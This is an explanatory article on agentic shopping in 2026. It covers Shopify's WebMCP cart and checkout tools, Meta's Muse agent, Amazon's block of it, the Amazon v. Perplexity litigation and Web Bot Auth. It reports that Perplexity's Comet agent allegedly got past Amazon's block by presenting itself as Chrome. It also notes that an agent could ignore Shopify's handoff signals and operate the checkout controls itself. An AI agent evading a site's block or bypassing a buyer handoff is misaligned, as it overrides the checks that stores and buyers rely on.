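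Most merchants use storefronts that Shopify hosts and renders from themes written in Liquid, its template language, so Shopify could add the script to all of these stores itself. Some larger merchants run "headless" storefronts, which they build and host separately while Shopify handles the products and orders. Shopify added the tools to a preview version of Hydrogen, its framework for headless storefronts, but these merchants had to update and publish their storefronts before agents could use the tools.

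### One request, from search to cart

Suppose a buyer has a clothing shop open and tells the browser agent, "Find me a blue jumper in medium and put it in my cart." The agent requests the page's tools from the browser and receives the ten listed above. It then calls `search_catalog` with a query such as "blue jumper". The tool returns matching products with their prices and availability, and a link to the full search results page.

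The agent picks a likely jumper and calls `get_product`, which returns every variant as structured data and shows which combinations of colour and size are in stock. The structured data is most useful at this step because, on the product page, a sold-out size might appear in grey, have a line through it, or look normal until someone clicks on it.

The agent can now open the jumper's page with `show_variant` for the buyer to see. The tool accepts an exact variant or part of the selection, such as a colour, and selects an available variant that matches. If the agent passes only "blue", the buyer may see a blue jumper in the wrong size, so the agent should pass the size too. Because this call opens a new page, the agent has to fetch the list of tools again.

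It then calls `update_cart` to add one medium blue jumper. If the request is ambiguous, perhaps because the agent left out the size, the tool returns the options without changing the cart, and the agent can ask the buyer which one to add. Once the jumper is in the cart, the agent can call `get_cart` to check the quantity and total. The whole task takes about five calls. Skipping `show_variant` would save one, but the buyer would not see the jumper before it went into the cart.

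### Acting in the buyer's own session

These tools work on the buyer's live session, so the buyer and the agent share one cart. If the buyer has already added a scarf, the agent sees it there and adds the jumper to the same cart. If the buyer is logged in to the store, `manage_orders` opens their order history. Otherwise, the store prompts them to log in first.

The cart tools run the same functions that apps on the store use to change the cart, and merchants' themes can attach their own behaviour to these functions. Many shops, for instance, open a cart drawer, a panel that slides in from the side, when someone adds an item. If the theme has connected its drawer to Shopify's standard function, the drawer also opens when an agent changes the cart. The buyer then sees the change, along with anything the merchant promotes in the drawer, such as matching socks or free shipping. An agent that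 built a separate cart on a server would bypass the theme's behaviour.

Sharing a session also means that the buyer and the agent can change the same cart at the same time. The buyer might remove the scarf while the agent is still working from a list that includes it. By late November, Shopify had redesigned `update_cart` to guard against this. The agent now sends the complete list of items the cart should contain, and the tool removes anything else from the cart. If the buyer has changed the cart since the agent last read it, the tool changes nothing and returns the current cart. Shopify had also added one tool for starting a cart and another for reading the store's UCP profile, and had replaced the tool for policy questions. The August set was a first version, as Weiss had predicted in the TAG discussion.

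Another weakness of that first version was that Shopify registered the same ten tools on every page of every store. WebMCP allows each page to register different tools, so a product page could offer a size guide that the home page doesn't have. nekuda thought the uniform set was a sensible way to begin, since it is much easier to manage across so many stores, but found that some tools failed on some pages as a result.

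Shopify also had limited ways to find out how well the tools worked for buyers. It could record when an agent called a tool, but a successful call doesn't show that the buyer got the right product. In W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) for 20 August, Weiss asked how a site could tell whether its tools worked well at scale and whether users had achieved what they wanted. He also asked which agents people were using, so that developers could test with them. He suggested something similar to the short line of text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. They didn't settle the question, but Farolino preferred a broader reporting system outside WebMCP because sites want to know whether an agent served its user even when it clicks through the page instead of calling tools.

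### Where the August tools stopped

When the buyer in the clothing shop is ready to pay, the agent calls `proceed_to_checkout`. The tool checks that the cart isn't empty and takes the buyer's tab to the checkout. The storefront's tools then disappear because the buyer has left the pages that registered them. In August, an agent that asked for a new list of tools found none for checkout.

nekuda sorted WebMCP tools into three types: those that answer questions, those that act on the page, and those that "transact", which means they move money or create a commitment that is hard to reverse. It found none of the third type among Shopify's ten, and wrote that the shopper still made the purchase. Under these limits, a confused agent could put the wrong jumper in the cart or empty a cart that the buyer had spent an hour filling, but it couldn't use the tools to spend the buyer's money.

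## September 2026: Amazon blocks Meta's agent, Shopify admits it

Shopify's August tools left the purchase to the buyer. In September, Meta launched a browser agent that could also buy things on other companies' sites. Amazon blocked the agent 12 days later, and Shopify announced a partnership with it the next day.

### Meta's agent and its browser in the cloud

Meta launched the agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. They can give it a single errand or a longer goal, for which it makes its own plan. Meta says Muse can book travel, fill in forms and negotiate, among other things, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse has a free version and that heavy users can pay $20 or $100 a month.

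Muse runs in Meta's cloud on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), which Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes as "a dedicated secure computer with its own browser". Each person has a separate one and can watch its browser at work. Shops therefore receive Muse's requests from Meta's cloud rather than from the buyer's computer, which could matter in court.

When Muse proposes an action online, a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or requires the buyer's approval. The buyer can limit a permission to one service, one transaction or a period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every step may start approving without reading, so Muse requests approval for sensitive actions and carries out low-risk ones the buyer has already authorized.

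Muse carries no advertising. But Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company was looking at ways to earn money from commerce, so Meta may develop a financial interest in where people shop.

### Amazon's complaints and Meta's answers

Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta declined. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then began blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday 20 September. Buyers who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and added that customers had agreed to those conditions.

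Bishop (2026) reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it that Muse would be using the store, that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and save customers' credentials.

Meta did not publicly answer the complaints about notice and identification, and it didn't respond to requests for comment from Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire. It had addressed credentials in its launch announcement, saying that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Whatever a person shares goes into secure storage, and the agent can use it without seeing it.

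TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) found that the two companies' accounts partly conflict, but both could be true. Meta's system keeps the password on the user's cloud machine, though Muse's AI model may never see it. Hiding the password from the model prevents a malicious web page from tricking the model into revealing it. But Amazon objected to the storage itself, and Meta doesn't deny storing the password.

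Amazon also objected more generally. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson told Bloomberg that applications that buy from other businesses for their customers should be open about what they do and accept it if a business doesn't want to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies.

The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app lists restaurants in its own catalogue, whereas Muse visits Amazon for somebody who already has an Amazon account. In *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant*, Gruber (2026) suggests a closer comparison with a human assistant, whom he could hire to buy things on Amazon and whom Amazon seemingly couldn't stop. He also thinks it's normal for a company to block software it hasn't authorized, and suspects that Meta does the same on Instagram and Facebook. Scale weakens his analogy, though, because the operator of a popular agent could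 learn what millions of people buy, while a human assistant learns only what one employer buys.

Hendrickson's principle should apply to Amazon's own "buy-for-me" feature too.

### Shopify's partnerships with Muse and Instinct

On 21 September, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, announced that his company was working with Muse "to enable agentic checkout with Shop Pay on all Shopify stores", as McSaveney quotes him. But the checkout tools that Shopify released a week later covered only eligible stores.

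Lütke named the payment service but did not say how Muse reaches the checkout. Meta could connect its servers to Checkout MCP, Shopify's server-side tools, if Shopify gave it permission to complete purchases, which most developers lacked. Muse could also use the tools on the checkout page from its own browser. Shopify's concept of co-browsing includes browsers on remote machines, so a browser in Meta's cloud would qualify.

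On 28 September, the day it released the checkout tools, Shopify announced a partnership with another agent, Instinct. Agents don't need a token from Shopify to use the tools on its pages, so these partnerships may be more about payment than access to the checkout.

Amazon and Shopify had already taken different sides over Perplexity, which was working with Shopify in the year that Amazon took it to court.

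### How Amazon came to sue Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that looks and works much like Chrome and runs on the buyer's computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, shops by repeatedly looking at the page and clicking. It sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, but the Assistant shopped there anyway. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself in order to avoid the block.

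In a letter dated 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop covertly using its agents in the store, "stop disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and respect Amazon's decisions about agents. Perplexity published a reply accusing Amazon of "bullying" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025). Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November.

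The dispute centred on the user-agent string, the line of text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Amazon wanted this line to show when an agent was active. Perplexity had a strong reason to refuse, because Amazon could then have used the line to block the Assistant. Under Web Bot Auth, agents sign their requests, which makes an identity harder to fake, but a company that expects stores to block its agent still has a reason not to sign.

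### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1984 US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. The law first covered government and financial computers and those holding national security information, but now covers any computer used in interstate commerce, including the servers of practically every online shop. A business can also sue under it if the intrusion costs at least $5,000 within a year.

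Shopping agents are a harder legal case than hackers, who have nobody's permission. An agent has the account holder's permission but perhaps not the store's, so a court has to decide whether the account holder or the company behind the agent entered the store's computers, and whether the account holder's permission is enough.

On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She had called it a close decision in an earlier tentative ruling. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Detecting and blocking Comet had cost Amazon well over $5,000 in staff time.

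A 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's contacts from several social networks in one place, supported her view. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the appeals court held that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even when users have shared their passwords with it. The platform was Facebook, whose owner, Meta, now runs an agent that relies on the permission of Amazon's customers.

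Chesney's order had little time to affect Perplexity. She delayed it for seven days so the company could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, then suspended the order while it considered the appeal.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Smith (2026), writing for three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concluded that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether the buyer's permission was enough.

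The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company. The court treated the Assistant as a tool, however advanced, and concluded that the buyer was using it to enter Amazon's computers. The buyer's browser requested pages from Amazon and displayed them on the buyer's computer. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and returned instructions but never communicated with Amazon's servers.

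Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a buyer's address and payment details at checkout without anyone thinking Apple has entered the store's computers. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to do next, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity. The court accepted that the Assistant seemed to do more than passively collect data, but held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's computers.

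This is the most debatable step in the ruling. If a company's servers choose every click, it seems odd to say the company is only supplying a tool. The court anticipated this problem and left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gained entry.

The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguities in such laws in favour of the accused. Under Amazon's reading, people who asked Comet to shop for them could have faced prosecution for helping Perplexity break in. Smith doubted that Congress had intended this.

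On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (FindLaw, 2026). It argued that Comet was "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, two days after Muse came out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### Whether Amazon can still use the CFAA

Amazon was relying on its Conditions of Use by the time it blocked Muse. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) gives two reasons: Muse had no name of its own that Amazon could list in robots.txt, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) "was gone".

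The August ruling against Amazon decided only that the company was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and the judges limited it to the Assistant's activity on Amazon.com. Still, Amazon would now find it hard to use the CFAA in the western states against an agent that works like Comet, unless it had new facts.

Comet runs on the buyer's computer, but Muse's browser runs on a machine in Meta's cloud, so a computer that Meta operates communicates with Amazon's servers. Meta therefore lacks one of the main facts in Perplexity's favour. If a court decided that Meta had entered Amazon's computers, the Power Ventures ruling would help Amazon, because Amazon had told Meta to keep Muse out. Meta could reply that each machine serves one person and follows that person's orders, and that it shouldn't matter whether the browser runs in a data centre or on a desk. The appeals court hasn't decided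 this, and either side could win.

Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. According to Constantin, it accuses the company of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity misdescribed how Comet works, it may be able to argue that the August ruling rests on an inaccurate record. But Constantin notes that the new complaint, like the block on Muse, relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

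In a footnote, Smith wrote that the appeals court's ruling doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service, which require agents to identify themselves. The terms are awkward to enforce, however, because they most clearly bind the customers who accepted them, and Amazon has little to gain from suing those customers. It may have a harder time enforcing the terms against an agent's maker.

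Nor did the ruling oblige Amazon to admit anyone. Amazon can still turn away any agent that it manages to recognise.

### Security, the shopping experience and the buyer's choice

Educated Guesswork, a technical blog, identifies three arguments in Amazon's complaint against Perplexity: flaws in Comet could endanger the buyer, Comet deprives the buyer of Amazon's personalised shopping, and Comet presents itself as Chrome. The blog points out that these are quite different issues. For example, an agent could identify itself correctly and still be insecure.

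Buyers have most reason to care about Amazon's security argument, but its evidence for that argument did poorly on appeal. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity argued that the expert hadn't fully reproduced the risks and that the company had since addressed them. The court called Amazon's evidence limited, but accepted that there was some evidence the Assistant could introduce risks. The court was judging one agent in one case, so its finding doesn't show that shopping agents in general are safe.

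Amazon also argued that the Assistant might miss the best price, delivery method or recommendation, and that customers would think less of Amazon as a result. The court found this harm rather abstract, and wasn't sure whom customers would blame, since they had chosen to use the Assistant. A buyer might gladly give up some recommendations to save half an hour. But a store has a legitimate worry, because it handles the complaint when the wrong item arrives.

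Agent makers reply that this is the buyer's decision. In a Verge report reproduced in techyes' *Amazon perplexity ai shopping agent block*, Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer compared Amazon's position to a store that lets customers bring a personal shopper only if the shopper works for the store. He called such a person a sales associate. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, which lends the comparison some support. Perplexity also claimed Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product.

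The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported Perplexity's reading of the law and urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers also filed briefs, since the outcome could affect any business with a website. The court wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

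The buyer's right to choose an agent is a good argument against treating agents as intruders, but a weaker one for requiring every store to serve them, because a store can still set rules for how its visitors behave. Buyers also can't count on an agent to act in their interest if its maker earns money by steering purchases. This is a reasonable concern with Meta, given its interest in commerce revenue.

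### Why Shopify gains where Amazon may lose

Perplexity attributed Amazon's behaviour to advertising rather than security. It wrote that Amazon should welcome easier shopping because it brings in more transactions, but that the company was "more interested in serving you ads". Amazon's advertising business, which sells sponsored places on its pages, earned $68 billion in 2025, or about 10% of the company's revenue, according to TechSpot.

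These places are valuable because people look at them. A buyer searching for a phone charger may scroll past several sponsored chargers and add a cable to the cart. An agent told to find the cheapest well-reviewed charger can ignore the sponsored listings and the cable. If enough people shopped through agents, sellers would have less reason to pay for the places. Advertising also costs Amazon far less to deliver than parcels do, so it probably makes up a larger share of the company's profit than of its revenue.

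Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers to divide along these lines and places Amazon among those that want to keep people's attention so they can sell it to advertisers and suggest further purchases. Amazon would also lose part of its relationship with the customer. If a buyer asks Muse for a charger instead of opening Amazon, Meta decides which stores to consider, and Amazon becomes one supplier among many.

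Shopify is in a different position, because most of its revenue rises with merchants' sales. When a buyer spends $100 on boots, Shopify earns about the same whether a person or an agent filled in the checkout. If an agent makes people more likely to finish their orders, Shopify earns more. Using Shop Pay for these purchases also keeps the payments within Shopify's own service.

Shopify's merchants may also need agents more than Amazon does. Many people start looking for a product on Amazon and few know the web address of a small boot shop, but an agent that compares stores could find the shop for them. Amazon's block could help these merchants too, because a buyer whose agent can't use Amazon may let it buy elsewhere.

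A merchant's interests aren't quite the same as Shopify's, though. The boot shop may also depend on add-on sales, newsletter sign-ups and customers who remember its name, and it could lose all of these when an agent does the shopping. Shopify earns its fee on the boots either way. It can also spread its risk across millions of merchants, while a single merchant bears the whole loss if agents make its customers less loyal.

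Although Amazon blocked Meta's agent in September and Shopify admitted it, both companies wanted a say in which agents could buy. Shopify risked much less by letting them in, but it was still deciding case by case who could complete purchases through its servers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said in autumn 2025 that he expected the company to "partner with third-party agents" over time.

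## 28 September 2026: the checkout tools

A week after the Muse announcement, Shopify gave browser agents a way to place orders without its case-by-case permission. Shopify calls the tools Checkout WebMCP, and its *Changelog* lists the release under September 2026 as "WebMCP support for checkout". The entry lacks the "Action required" label that Shopify puts on changes developers must respond to.

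Shopify released three tools that day. An agent reads the checkout with `get_checkout`, changes it with `update_checkout` and places the order with `complete_checkout`. All three act on the checkout open in the buyer's tab, so the agent doesn't have to specify which one. Each returns the checkout object that Shopify's servers already used for UCP, or an error object if the call fails.

An eligible checkout registers these tools when the page opens, so an agent coming from the storefront has to request a new list from the browser.

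### What `get_checkout` reads

`get_checkout` returns the items with their quantities and prices, the buyer's details so far, the delivery options, the totals and a status. It also returns a list of messages about whatever still blocks the order.

A message can include a severity, which indicates who has to solve the problem. According to the UCP documentation for Shopify's servers, `recoverable` means that the agent can fix the problem with an update, such as adding a missing postal code. `requires_buyer_input` means that the merchant needs something the agent can't supply through the tools, and `requires_buyer_review` means that buyers have to look at the checkout themselves.

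UCP also has standard codes for common problems, so an agent doesn't have to interpret each merchant's wording. For example, the code is `address_undeliverable` if the shop can't deliver to an address and `payment_failed` if a payment fails. UCP recommends that merchants mark such errors as recoverable, so that the agent can ask the buyer for another address or payment method instead of stopping with a general error.

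The tools don't cover elements that merchants' apps add to the page, such as a gift message or a delivery calendar. Shopify leaves any interaction with those to the buyer.

### What `update_checkout` can change

An agent calls `update_checkout` with part of the checkout object, which can include contact details, a delivery address and method, discount codes and payment details. It can also fill in "declared fields", which hold extra information such as the customs code for a parcel to South Korea. The agent reads the definition of each field, gets the value from the buyer and submits it. If the buyer gave the value at the cart stage and the store accepted it, Shopify carries it over to the checkout.

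The tool returns the checkout with recalculated totals. Shopify runs its usual checks on the new details, and the changes appear on the page, so a buyer who is watching can notice if the agent picked an old address.

Shopify says the tool replaces these details, as an update on its servers does, so a partial update from a browser agent could remove any it leaves out. For instance, if the checkout already has one discount code and the buyer finds a second, the agent should send both to be safe, then check the result.

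The agent can't change the items. Shopify says `update_checkout` ignores any list of items it receives, rather than rejecting it. An agent that tries to raise the quantity from one jumper to two could get back an otherwise normal checkout that still contains one jumper. Unless it compares the result with its request, it may tell the buyer that two are on the way.

This limit prevents an agent from mistakenly adding goods after the buyer has seen the cart, but the agent could still send the order to the wrong address.

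The tool also ignores "attribution", the data that credits a sale to a website or advertising campaign. An agent's operator can supply this data through Shopify's servers instead.

### What `complete_checkout` does

`complete_checkout` tries to place the order. An agent should call it only after the buyer has seen and approved the order. Shopify may still not accept the order if the bank refuses the payment or the merchant needs something more from the buyer.

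The agent checks the status to find out whether the purchase went through. If it is `completed`, the checkout object contains an order with a number and a link to the order page. If it is `complete_in_progress`, the merchant is still processing the order, and the agent should wait and read the checkout again. If it is `requires_escalation`, the buyer has to act.

An agent may get no status when a purchase succeeds, because a successful order takes the buyer to the thank-you page and the browser may return `null`. The agent should then request the new list of tools and call `get_checkout`, which returns the receipt if the buyer is on that page.

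An agent that calls `complete_checkout` again without first reading the checkout takes an unnecessary risk of placing a second order. On Shopify's servers, the code that marks a repeated request goes in a part of the call named `meta`, which the browser tools don't accept. Shopify may block a second order from the same checkout in another way, but reading the checkout takes only one call.

### The two navigation tools

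Shopify's later documentation adds two tools that navigate the buyer's tab. The agent uses `navigate_to_storefront` to leave the checkout and return to the shop. This tool is available only if the store has an online storefront.

An agent needs `navigate_to_storefront` when the buyer wants to change the items during checkout. If the buyer decides on a second scarf, the agent calls this tool, fetches the storefront's tools, changes the quantity with `update_cart` and calls `proceed_to_checkout`. It then has to fetch the checkout's tools and read the checkout again, because the new quantity may have changed the shipping cost or the discount.

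The other tool, `navigate_checkout`, is useful only for stores that spread the checkout over three pages. It takes the buyer to the next step or back to an earlier one.

Neither Checkout WebMCP tool can cancel a checkout, although Shopify's servers have a tool that ends one immediately and permanently. If the buyer changes their mind before ordering, the agent can go back to the storefront or stop.

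### One purchase from address to receipt

The buyer in the clothing shop has a blue jumper for $84 and a scarf for $36 in the cart, is signed in to Shop Pay with a saved card, and tells the agent to check out. (The prices, the discount code and the 8% tax rate are invented.)

The agent calls `proceed_to_checkout`, fetches the new tools and calls `get_checkout`. Much simplified, the result might look like this:

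```json
{
  "status": "incomplete",
  "totals": [
    { "type": "subtotal", "amount": 12000, "display_text": "Subtotal" }
  ],
  "messages": [
    {
      "type": "warning",
      "code": "missing_shipping_address",
      "content": "Shipping address is required",
      "path": "$.fulfillment"
    }
  ]
}
```

The amount is in cents, so the goods cost $120.00. Shipping and tax haven't been added yet because the shop doesn't have a delivery address. The `path` shows where the address belongs in the checkout object.

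The agent asks the buyer for the address and sends it with `update_checkout`. The checkout now offers standard shipping for $6, which it has selected, and express shipping for $14. The buyer needs the jumper by Friday, so the agent chooses express with a second update. The buyer then remembers a code from the shop's newsletter, `KNIT10`, which takes 10% off the goods, and the agent sends that too. The totals change with each update:

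| After the update | Goods | Discount | Shipping | Tax | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address added | $120.00 | none | $6.00 | $9.60 | $135.60 |
| Express shipping chosen | $120.00 | none | $14.00 | $9.60 | $143.60 |
| Discount code added | $120.00 | $12.00 | $14.00 | $8.64 | $130.64 |

The code saves the buyer $12.96 rather than $12.00 because this shop taxes the discounted price of the goods. The checkout calculates the total, so the agent doesn't need to know the tax rule. The agent must still check that the total fell, because an expired code would have left it at $143.60.

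The status is now `ready_for_complete`. The agent shows the buyer the order: one medium blue jumper, one scarf, express delivery to the address given, and $130.64 on the saved card. The buyer agrees, and the agent calls `complete_checkout`.

The tab moves to the thank-you page before the result arrives, and the agent receives `null`. It fetches the list of tools again and calls `get_checkout`, which now returns the status `completed`, an order number and a link to the order. The agent can tell the buyer that the purchase went through.

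The agent made six calls to the checkout's tools, from the first reading to the receipt. It could have made one fewer by sending the delivery choice and the discount code together. It couldn't have sent the delivery choice with the address, because the shop offered delivery options only after it had the address.

### When the bank wants a code

If the buyer's bank instead wants to verify the payment, `complete_checkout` returns `requires_escalation` and no order. This is a handoff, so the agent has to stop, tell the buyer what is needed and wait.

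The buyer enters the code from the bank in the same tab. Afterwards, Shopify tells the agent to refresh the list of tools and call `get_checkout`. If the status is `completed`, the agent only has to report the receipt. If steps remain, the agent can continue with them. It shouldn't assume the order went through just because the bank's window has closed.

The buyer may also have to log in to Shop Pay or review part of the order. Some handoffs come from the merchant's apps. For example, a wine shop's app might require the buyer to confirm their age, and the agent has no tool for that.

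Shopify also tells agents not to "work around a tool by operating the page's controls yourself". An agent that can read the buyer's text messages should therefore still let the buyer enter the bank's code. But this is only an instruction to developers. The tools clearly signal when an agent should stop, but the fields and buttons remain on the page, and an agent that can click could ignore the signal and try to use them.

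### Checkouts without tools

Shopify doesn't register the tools on every checkout. In November 2026, its exclusions were:

- business-to-business checkouts, where one company buys from another;
- embedded checkouts, which appear inside another company's app or site, and checkouts inside mobile apps that use Shopify's software kits;
- checkouts that contain goods from another shop;
- draft orders, which a merchant prepares for a customer, along with changes to existing orders and requests for payment on them.

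If an agent finds no checkout tools, it should leave the buyer to finish the purchase on the page. The September release did not affect merchants who sell only wholesale. A merchant who sells both wholesale and retail could have the tools on the retail checkout but not on the wholesale one.

Support for the tools in the older three-page checkout seems to have changed during the autumn. On 16 October, McSaveney reported that the tools appeared there only if the buyer used Shop Pay. On 24 October, Shopify mentioned `navigate_to_storefront` in its guide to the storefront tools but not `navigate_checkout`. By 22 November, it had documented `navigate_checkout`, and the three-page version wasn't on its list of excluded checkouts.

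Shopify therefore probably widened its support between mid-October and late November. The evidence for the timing is indirect, because the October guide mainly covered the storefront and could have left out a checkout tool that already existed. In late November, Shopify still referred to "eligible" three-page checkouts, so some may not have the tools.

### Checkout WebMCP and Checkout MCP compared

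A developer can now reach Shopify's checkout through browser tools or through Checkout MCP, the server-side tools. The two sets share a checkout object and three tool names, but an agent can do different things with each.

| | Checkout WebMCP | Checkout MCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the agent runs | In the buyer's browser, on the checkout page | On its operator's server |
| Which checkout it uses | The one open in the tab | One it creates and refers to by an identifier |
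| How it identifies itself | Web Bot Auth signatures on the browser's requests | A token or a signed request |
| What decides whether it can place the order | The page, the buyer's session and the state of the checkout | Permission from Shopify, and a sales channel the merchant has enabled |
| Items | Fixed at checkout | The agent can change them |
| Credit for the sale | Ignores attribution data | Accepts attribution data |
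| Handoff | The buyer acts in the same tab | The agent sends the buyer a link |
| Cancelling | No tool | `cancel_checkout` |
| Repeated order requests | No `meta` field for a repeat code | Requires a repeat code |

Shopify still prefers Checkout MCP for agents that aren't already in the buyer's browser. With Checkout MCP, an agent doesn't need an open tab or an experimental browser feature, and it can change the items without returning to the storefront.

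Most developers lack Shopify's permission to place orders, so the recommended route for them still ends with a link for the buyer. But a developer whose agent runs in the browser can get a completed order.

Shopify may treat the two routes differently because a browser agent works on one checkout in front of a buyer who can see the page and intervene, while an agent on a server could create checkouts at hundreds of stores without anyone watching. This reason is weaker for agents like Muse, which uses a browser in its operator's cloud, because the buyer may not be watching that page either.

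Handoffs are simpler in the browser because the buyer is already on the checkout page. An agent on a server has to send the buyer a link, which may lead to the store's `myshopify.com` address, the store's own checkout domain or Shop Pay's site. Shopify therefore tells developers not to require the link to match the store's address, although they should refuse one that doesn't use an encrypted connection. A buyer who receives the link in a chat may wonder whether it is genuine.

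Another advantage of the server tools is "buyer consent", a record of what the buyer allows the merchant to do with their data. It is separate from the buyer's confirmation of the order. Shopify announced in October that Checkout MCP and Cart MCP supported it. In Shopify's sample, a buyer agrees to promotional emails but hasn't agreed to marketing texts, analytics or the sale of personal data. Shopify didn't mention Checkout WebMCP in the announcement, but buyers using it can make these choices on the page if the merchant offers them there.

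### How Web Bot Auth identifies an agent

Shopify asks browser agents to sign their requests with Web Bot Auth. Websites have traditionally recognised software by its user-agent string, the line of text at the centre of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, but anyone can copy another program's string. A site can also keep a list of the internet addresses that a company's software uses, but those addresses change. *Web Bot Auth*, from specification.website, gives both weaknesses as reasons for signing requests.

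The method begins with a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a web directory. Software with the private key can produce signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them, but it is impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign selected parts of the request, such as the site's address. It then adds three lines to the request. `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts and details such as the time of signing. `Signature` contains the signature itself. `Signature-Agent` points to the directory with the public key, as http.dev's *Signature-Agent* explains.

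The site gets the public key from the directory and checks the signature against the request. The check fails if somebody has altered a signed part or used a different private key. If it succeeds, the request comes from someone with access to the operator's signing key, and the site can apply any rules it has for that operator.

On Shopify's stores, agents with a valid signature are exempt from the strictest request limits. Shopify introduced these limits on 7 May 2026, according to the forum thread *Theme dev proxy intermittently returns 403 / "Verify your connection"*. The developer who started the thread reported that the change also affected one of Shopify's own programs, which developers use to preview a store's design, and that its requests sometimes failed with a demand to verify the connection.

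An operator's signature must be valid, because Shopify treats a request with an invalid one as unsigned. In *Third-party Web Bot Auth crawler receives immediate 429s from OCI*, Reed_Whetstone described a crawler that worked from a home internet connection but immediately received "too many requests" errors when run from a cloud data centre. Shopify's staff found that both sets of requests had the `Signature-Agent` line but that neither signature passed the check. Shopify's ordinary defences against automated traffic then blocked only the requests from the data centre.

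This could matter to companies whose agents run in the cloud. A site may not be able to distinguish an unsigned agent on the buyer's own computer from the buyer, because the agent sends its requests through the buyer's browser and home connection. An unsigned agent in a data centre is easier to suspect, so the cloud operator has more to gain from signing. It can also sign more safely, because the private key stays on its own machines. If a company put the key into a browser extension, anybody who installed the extension could try to extract it, so the company would need another arrangement, such as having its server produce the signatures.

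A valid signature doesn't establish who is running the software. Shopify lets merchants generate signatures for crawling their own stores, and squirrelscan's *Web Bot Auth* explains how to add such signatures to requests from its website-auditing program. The site can then link the requests to a merchant's authorization, even though another company made the program. Someone who stole an operator's private key could also sign requests as that operator.

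A signature also doesn't give an agent the right to buy. Shopify's servers check a related kind of signature against a public key in the agent's UCP profile, but signing alone doesn't let the agent complete a checkout.

If Muse signed its requests, Amazon could no longer complain that the agent didn't identify itself, but it could still object to Meta storing customers' credentials. A signature identifies an agent's operator but can't show whether the agent is secure, competent or honest. It also can't show that the buyer agreed to the order, because the agent's software would sign the order the same way even if the buyer had never seen it.

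## Paying with Shop Pay and confirming the order

A shop can use a signature to identify who runs an agent, but it also needs a payment that the buyer has agreed to. For payment, Shopify relies mainly on its own service, Shop Pay, which saves a buyer's cards and addresses for use at every store that accepts it.

According to Shopify's *Shop Pay payment handler specification*, a buyer's Shop Pay account, or "wallet", can include cards, payment in instalments, and Shop Cash, which is a balance the buyer can spend at stores. A buyer can pay part of an order with Shop Cash and the rest with a card.

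To log in at checkout, a buyer typically enters an email address and then a one-time code that Shopify sends to their phone. A browser that remembers the buyer can make this quicker, so an agent working in the buyer's own browser may find them already logged in. An agent such as Meta's Muse uses a browser in its operator's cloud, which the buyer has never used, so the buyer will probably have to log in there at least once.

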